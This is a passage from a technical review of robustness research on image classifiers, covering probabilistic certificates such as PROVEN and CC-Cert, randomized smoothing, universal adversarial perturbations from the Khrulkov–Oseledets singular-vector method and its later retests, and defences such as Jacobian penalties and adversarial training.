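Attacks can show that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust, since a better attack may exist. A certificate puts an upper bound on failure. Oseledets contributed to several methods that put an upper bound on how often a classifier fails when the change to its input is random.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) builds on methods that use a network's weights to find a linear lower bound on its margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. If the bound stays positive for every perturbation within a limit ε, none of these perturbations can change the prediction to the rival class. This worst-case test assumes that every pixel changes in the most harmful direction.

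PROVEN assumes instead that the pixel changes are independent, symmetric around zero and no larger than ε. Let μ be the value of the linear function at the original image and A its list of weights. The probability that the rival wins is then at most

exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

where ‖A‖ is the 2-norm. Random changes largely cancel out, so the network tolerates larger ones. For a small MNIST network, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% raised the certified limit on each pixel from 0.027 to 0.049, an increase of 79%. For a seven-layer CIFAR network the increase was only 11%. Both figures are averages over ten images.

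### How CC-Cert bounds the failure rate

PROVEN needs the network's weights and covers only added noise. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021), co-authored by Oseledets and published at AAAI in 2022, needs only the network's output probabilities and covers any transformation that can be sampled at random, such as a rotation or a blur.

The analysis starts with a lemma about margins. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image. If every class's probability changes by less than d, the predicted class stays the same. For example, if the top two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.20, d is 0.25. After changes smaller than that, the top class remains above 0.45 and every other class remains below 0.45.

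Let Z be the largest change in any class's probability under a random transformation. The failure probability is then at most P(Z ≥ d). To bound this, Pautov and colleagues used the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, which holds for every t > 0:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

The inequality holds because exp(t(Z − d)) is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ d and is positive otherwise, so its average is at least the probability that Z ≥ d. A good choice of t can make the bound very small. If Z were always 0.05 and d were 0.25, t = 100 would give a bound of exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

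The true average E[exp(tZ)] is unknown, and a sample average may be too low. The method guards against this as follows:

1. Draw n = 200 random transformations of the image and compute Z for each.
2. Compute the bound from the sample average for 500 values of t, and keep the smallest.
3. Repeat both steps k = 30 times with new transformations.
4. Take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by δ = 0.9, which raises it further.

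An image counts as certified if the network classifies the original correctly and the final number is below a chosen failure limit. The table gives some of the results, each on 500 test images. For comparison, it includes the share of images that the network classified correctly under all 20 transformation settings on a fixed grid.

| Transformation | Trained on transformed images? | Correct at all 20 settings | Certified, limit 10⁻⁴ | Certified, limit 10⁻¹⁰ |
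|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | No | 73.4% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast up to 40% | No | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | No | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | Yes | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | No | 18.8% | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | Yes | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

For most transformations, the certified share is close to the share that passed the grid test, so the bounds are not overly conservative. Contrast is an exception, with a gap of 22 percentage points even at the looser limit.

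### How far to trust the bound

The computed number can still be too low. Pautov and colleagues proved that, for a given t, the probability of its falling below the true Chernoff–Cramér bound is less than

(1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²))ᵏ

where C is the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. Their theorem assumes that C is about 1. With their settings, n(1 − δ)² is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the result depends heavily on C:

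| C | Bound on the probability of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3)³⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2 | (1/1.5)³⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | (1/1.08)³⁰ ≈ 0.10 |
| 10 | (1/1.02)³⁰ ≈ 0.55 |

A value of 10 is easy to reach, because the exponential magnifies rare large changes. If t = 100 and Z is 0.05 for 99% of transformations and 0.15 for the rest, C is about 9.9. The theorem also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks t based on the sample, which makes low results more likely.

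Certificates at 10⁻¹⁰ depend especially heavily on the assumption about C. Suppose that one rotation in 20,000 changes the answer and the others barely affect the probabilities. There is a 74% chance that all 6,000 draws would miss the harmful rotations, and the method could then report a failure rate far below the true 5 × 10⁻⁵. No method can rule out such rare failures from 6,000 draws without assuming something about the unsampled cases.

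Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, kept the margin lemma but dropped the assumption about C. They counted how often Z stayed below d and continued sampling until the count was conclusive. Their guarantee is sounder but makes a weaker claim, certifying only that the failure rate was below 5%. For an ImageNet ResNet under rotation, they certified 54% of images with an average of 5,820 samples each. They also applied the method to a vision transformer.

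Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, instead estimated C from the sample. They applied the method to software that detects fake voices and noted that C generally differs between transformations. The average bound on the probability of error was about 10⁻¹² when they filtered out high frequencies, but 0.17 for background noise and 0.24 for room echo, which confirms that C matters in practice. Estimating C helps, but the estimate can also miss transformations too rare to appear in the sample.

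Even a correct CC-Cert bound applies only to transformations drawn at random, while an attacker can choose the worst one. For combined changes of scale and brightness on MNIST, the method certified 13.4% of images for the normally trained network at the 10⁻¹⁰ limit, but only 13.0% passed the grid test. If both figures come from the same 500 images, at least two certified images failed at a setting an attacker could have chosen. The gap between random and chosen changes is much wider for universal perturbations. Khrulkov and Oseledets's pattern is one of about 2 to the power 150,528 ways to raise or lower every colour value by 10, so random draws would almost never come near it. Pautov and colleagues left worst-case analysis to future work.

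### Later certificates

Oseledets's group has since worked on certificates that cover even the worst-case change to an input, within a set limit. They rely on randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's output with its average over many randomly altered copies of the input. This average changes slowly as the input changes, so a small enough change cannot flip a clear decision. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network, which is slower to run. It holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the average has to be estimated.

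*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to networks that recognise new classes from a few examples by comparing lists of features. It proves that, with noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed features move at most √(2/(πσ²)) times as far as the input. If σ = 1 and the features lie 0.4 from the decision boundary, no change to the image with a 2-norm below about 0.5 can change the predicted class. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) smooths over transformations such as shifts and blurs. For shifts of up to 56 pixels on ImageNet, it certifies 49% of images, compared with 45% and 28% for two earlier methods.

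Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to speaker recognition in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. For sound, however, a certified distance is hard to interpret unless its units are clear. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that adding the noise to the sound wave and adding it to features computed from the wave produce guarantees about different things, and that processing the sound after adding the noise can change the size of the perturbation by orders of magnitude.

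## Comparisons and repeat tests: how the 2018 method was received

Khrulkov presented the singular-vector method in a spotlight talk at CVPR in 2018. According to Paper Copilot's *CVPR statistics*, the conference accepted 979 of 3,359 submissions that year, or 29%, and gave spotlights to 224, or 6.7% of submissions. Skoltech reported that the conference accepts only about 6.6% of submissions, but that figure is almost certainly the spotlight rate.

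Khrulkov told Skoltech that the paper's simple idea had led to "stronger results than in previous work". This is true when only a few images are available, but the 2016 algorithm gets stronger results with many. In their 2018 survey of attacks on computer vision, Akhtar and Mian described the method more exactly, saying in a single sentence that it achieves relatively high fooling rates from a small number of images. They left it out of their table of twelve leading attacks.

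### A simpler method that also uses 64 images

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, also built a universal perturbation from a singular vector, but without using a hidden layer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take 64 images and compute a separate perturbation for each, using the gradient of the loss, the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool.
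2. Rescale each perturbation to a 2-norm of 1.
3. Stack the 64 perturbations as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's leading singular vector and scale it to the desired size.

This matrix has about 9.6 million entries, compared with 7.7 trillion in Khrulkov and Oseledets's calculation, so standard software can handle it directly. The gradient version is the singular-vector method with the loss as the "layer", p = q = 2 and every row rescaled to the same length.

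Kamath and colleagues also tried to prove that the procedure works. Let v be the leading direction and λ the average squared cosine of the angle between v and the single-image perturbations, so that λ = 1 if they all lie along one line. Let F be the fooling rate of the single-image attack. They assume that any change reaching far enough in an image's own attack direction will fool the network on that image. A pattern along v that is c times as long as the longest single-image perturbation then has a fooling rate of at least

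F − (1 − λ) / (1 − 1/c²)

provided that c is greater than 1/√λ. If λ is 0.9, a pattern twice as long loses at most 13 percentage points. If λ is 0.1, a pattern four times as long may lose 96 points, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Kamath and colleagues show that the singular values drop quickly on CIFAR-10, but a quick drop does not by itself put λ near 1.

The proof also has a gap, because a squared cosine is the same for v and −v. If half the images have attack direction v and the other half −v, then λ is 1, but adding v pushes only half the images towards their decision boundaries. The argument therefore guarantees only that the better of v and −v achieves at least half the stated rate.

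A second theorem shows that the number of images needed to estimate v grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixel values, if v stands out clearly from the next direction. Khrulkov and Oseledets had assumed without proof that a small sample was enough for their method. In practice, Kamath and colleagues found that 64 images worked as well as 1,024.

Kamath and colleagues' attack is weaker than the 2018 one. On VGG-19, the gradient version had a fooling rate of 21% at a 2-norm of 32 and 38% at a 2-norm of 64, compared with 60% for the singular-vector method. The 38% is probably the closer match, though this depends on how they scaled the pixels. They write that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and that the average image has a 2-norm of 450, but 150,528 values between 0 and 1 cannot have a 2-norm above 388. They probably used the standard preprocessing for these networks, which also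 divides the values by about 0.23. On that scale, changing every colour value by 10 out of 255 gives a 2-norm of about 67, which is close to 64.

Kamath and colleagues concede that the 2018 attack is stronger and recommend their own for its simplicity, since the attacker doesn't have to choose a layer or the norms p and q. They also write that their attack requires no details of the model. However, all three single-image attacks they use need gradients, which normally means white-box access.

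### Attack strength and economy with data

In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues collected the reported fooling rates for a dozen methods on ImageNet networks. The table shows a selection, plus one later result from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023).

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
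| FFF (2017) | None from ImageNet | 47.1% | 43.6% |
| Singular-vector method (2018) | 64 from ImageNet | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| GD-UAP (2018) | None from ImageNet | 63.1% | 64.7% |
| AAA (2018) | None from ImageNet | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) | 10,000 from ImageNet | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| GAP (2018) | ImageNet training images | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| Cos-UAP with jigsaw images (2021) | None from ImageNet | 89.5% | 86.8% |
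| DF-UAP (2020) | ImageNet training images | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Cos-UAP (2021) | ImageNet training images | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Stochastic gradient aggregation (2023) | 10,000 from ImageNet | 98.4% | 97.7% |

Most of these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, so gaps of a few points may reflect differences between trained copies of the networks. The gap of more than 35 points between the singular-vector method and the best later ones is far too large to have that cause.

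The newer methods find their patterns in two main ways, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). Generator-based methods such as GAP train a second network to produce the pattern. Noise-based methods such as DF-UAP adjust the pattern itself, much as training adjusts a network's weights. DF-UAP, Cos-UAP and stochastic gradient aggregation work directly on the network's final output. FFF, GD-UAP and the singular-vector method are designed to disturb hidden layers instead, and they have lower fooling rates. This supports the view that disturbing a hidden layer is only a rough proxy for changing the network's answer.

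The strongest patterns may also work differently from stripes and false edges. Zhang and colleagues describe DF-UAP patterns that push images towards a chosen class, and the one for "sea lion" looks like a sea lion to a human observer. When they compared the network's outputs for the image alone, the pattern alone and the two together, the faint pattern influenced the combined output more than the image did, so the image in effect acted as noise.

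A high fooling rate matters most to an attacker with plenty of suitable images. An attacker who has a network but not its training images needs a method that works with few images or none. When images were scarce, the 2018 method clearly outperformed the 2016 algorithm. Kamath and colleagues note that the 2016 algorithm fooled VGG-19 on only 14% of images when Khrulkov and Oseledets gave it 64 images.

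GD-UAP ended that lead in 2018 without using any ImageNet images, and in 2021 Cos-UAP reached 87% on VGG-19 with artificial jigsaw images instead of photographs. The singular-vector method arguably doesn't need photographs either, since Tursynbek and colleagues found that it works almost as well with plain white images.

Liu and colleagues then narrowed the gap with a strong attack that needs fewer images. Many noise-based attacks compute a gradient on a small batch of images, take its sign and move every pixel value by a fixed step. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size. If the gradient for one pixel value is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next, the two steps cancel, although the second gradient is far larger. Liu and colleagues instead make a series of trial steps on small batches, add up the raw gradients, and take the sign of the sum. In the example, the sum is 0.99, so the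 pixel value moves up.

With 500 images, their method had a fooling rate of 89% on VGG-19, compared with 25% for the 2016 algorithm. On ResNet-152, its rate fell from 93% with 10,000 images to 52% with 500, so using fewer images still makes it less effective on some networks. They did not test samples as small as 64 images.

The newer methods have a much smaller advantage when the attacker uses the pattern on a different kind of network. Liu and colleagues' pattern, made from VGG-19, fooled VGG-16 on 96% of images but ResNet-152 on only 51%. Khrulkov and Oseledets's pattern, also made from VGG-19, had fooled ResNet50 on 47%. The comparison is loose because the two ResNets differ, but much of the later progress seems to be limited to the network used to make the pattern and its close relatives.

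Senih Avdovic (2025), at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared the 2016 and 2018 methods on four newer, compact networks in a project called *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review*. The 2018 method was better with very few images. With enough data, the 2016 method reached fooling rates above 80% more reliably, and it worked on all four networks. The 2018 method often needed extensive tuning, and its success varied greatly between networks. Avdovic's project summary omits the networks' names and fooling rates, but its conclusions agree with the published figures.

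### The group's own retest and the sparse attack

Oseledets returned to the method with Kuvshinova and another colleague in a 2024 preprint, which became a journal article in 2025. They ran the 2018 attack on nine networks, most of them newer than the three in the original paper. They computed the patterns from 256 images and searched for the best layer and value of q on each network. They also introduced a sparse version that changes only 5% of the pixels.

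The sparse attack adds one step to each round of the power method. After multiplying by Aᵀ, it keeps the k largest entries in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, (0.2, −3, 1, 0.5) becomes (0, −3, 1, 0), and taking signs then gives (0, −1, 1, 0). The attack starts with a larger k and lowers it gradually, because cutting too many entries at once makes the iteration more likely to settle on a poor pattern.

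The table gives the fooling rates, including those of a standard noise-based attack that uses stochastic gradient descent.

| Network | Stochastic gradient attack | Singular-vector method | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 17.2% | 50.1% | 94.6% |
| WideResNet101 | 15.0% | 36.4% | 94.4% |
| ResNet152 | 15.1% | 35.9% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 16.4% | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 89.1% |
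| DeiT (vision transformer) | 19.2% | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 13.1% | 27.9% | 85.0% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 17.1% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 15.2% |

The singular-vector method beat the stochastic gradient attack on all nine networks, so its advantage with small samples was not limited to VGG. But its average fooling rate was only 32%, and on eight of the nine networks its rate was below the 44% it had reached on ResNet50 in 2018. The method fooled ResNet152 on 36% of images, while the 2016 algorithm had reached 84% on that network with more data, so a low rate here does not show that a network is robust.

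The retest confirmed that early layers are the best targets, but it contradicted the 2018 finding that the attack works best near q = 5. On most of the newer networks, lower values worked better for both versions of the attack, and the best sparse pattern for every network in the table used q = 1. At q = 1 the attack maximises the total disturbance across the layer, so many small disturbances usually seem to do more damage than a few large ones. The original result may still hold for the dense attack on VGG-19, which Khrulkov and Oseledets used for their test.

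The sparse attack's much higher fooling rates are not directly comparable with the dense attack's, because Kuvshinova and colleagues limited the dense patterns to a change of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255 but let the sparse patterns change each altered pixel by up to 255. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing all three colour values of 2,509 pixels by 255 gives a 2-norm of about 22,100, or 5.7 times that of the dense pattern. The changed pixels are plainly visible as bright or dark dots, although a person can still recognise the picture.

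Kuvshinova and colleagues also looked for how many dots it takes to match the dense attack's fooling rate. On ResNet152, 0.27% of the pixels, or about 135 dots, were enough. Such a pattern has a 2-norm of up to about 5,100, compared with 3,880 for the dense one. The sparse attack therefore changes very few pixels, but it isn't clearly more efficient when size is measured by the 2-norm.

Their comparison does not include the same number of randomly placed dots at the same strength. This control matters because the transfer results suggest that some networks are vulnerable to almost any pattern of this kind. Sparse patterns computed from the other eight networks fooled ResNet101 on 76% to 98% of images, and the pattern from ViT, a very different network, did better than ResNet101's own. Random dots might account for a good part of the 95%.

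EfficientNetB3 withstood every attack. Kuvshinova and colleagues suggest that its design restricts the flow of gradients, which makes it harder to compute a good perturbation. This can't be the whole explanation, because sparse patterns computed from other networks, without using its gradients, fooled it on only 9% to 15% of images.

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is an obvious defence against isolated dots. It reduced the sparse attack's fooling rate on EfficientNetB0 from 37% to 17%, but on DenseNet161 the rate stayed at about 80% or higher for every filter size. Clipping unusually large values inside the network is another possible defence, since the dots tend to produce such values.

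Searching for good settings for the sparse attack took 765 hours of computing on NVIDIA A100 graphics cards, or 85 hours per network. Khrulkov and Oseledets's reported time of about a minute is for computing one pattern with the settings already known, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar network may need far longer.

Tsymboi, Oseledets and two colleagues extended the method to text classifiers in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models* (2023). Kuvshinova and colleagues cite this work as a sign that the approach has spread beyond computer vision.

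### Jacobian penalties and other defences

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested penalizing the largest singular value of a hidden layer's Jacobian during training. Other groups tested related penalties on the Jacobian of the network's final output, mainly against single-image attacks. This avoids one weakness of the original proposal, because moving a scale factor from one layer to the next can shrink a hidden layer's Jacobian but leaves the final output's Jacobian unchanged.

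*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty made networks more robust to DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and an attack that alters only a few pixels. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports gains against random noise as well. In both papers, the penalty worked better when combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images.

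These two penalties use the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. This equals the sum of its squared singular values and takes less computation to estimate than the largest singular value. For the earlier example matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the sum is 50, and the square of the largest singular value contributes 45 of it.

The method most similar to the 2018 proposal is in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), which penalises the largest (p,q)-singular value itself and computes it with a power method. The paper also connects this penalty with adversarial training, whose attacks repeatedly step along a gradient and pull the result back within the size limit. On a linear approximation of the network, each step becomes a round of the power method as the step size grows without limit, so adversarial training already acts to some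 extent like a Jacobian penalty. However, this analysis treats each image separately, while a universal perturbation exploits a direction that many images share. The 2021 test of a Jacobian penalty against universal perturbations is therefore more direct evidence that such penalties help.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues considered adversarial training the only defence that strong white-box attacks had not broken. It is slow against universal perturbations because a good universal pattern takes many steps to compute. If a pattern takes N steps and every network update uses a new one, training takes up to N + 1 times as long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this delay by computing patterns in advance, but a network can learn to resist those patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones.

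Later methods compute patterns during training. One of them, shared adversarial training, takes about 20 times as much computation as ordinary training. Universal adversarial training needs much less computation because it updates a single pattern as the network trains. A 2021 refinement keeps a separate pattern for each class, which Zhang and colleagues say improved robustness by a large margin. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove the pattern, along with a detector that flags altered images.

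By 2025, attackers could compute universal perturbations without any images, as Yan and Tian did from a network's weights. Avdovic's project and the retest by Kuvshinova and colleagues both found that newer classifiers remain vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Kuvshinova and colleagues used standard trained networks, the newest from about 2020, so their fooling rates do not measure how well universal perturbations work against adversarially trained networks or the larger image models in use in 2026.
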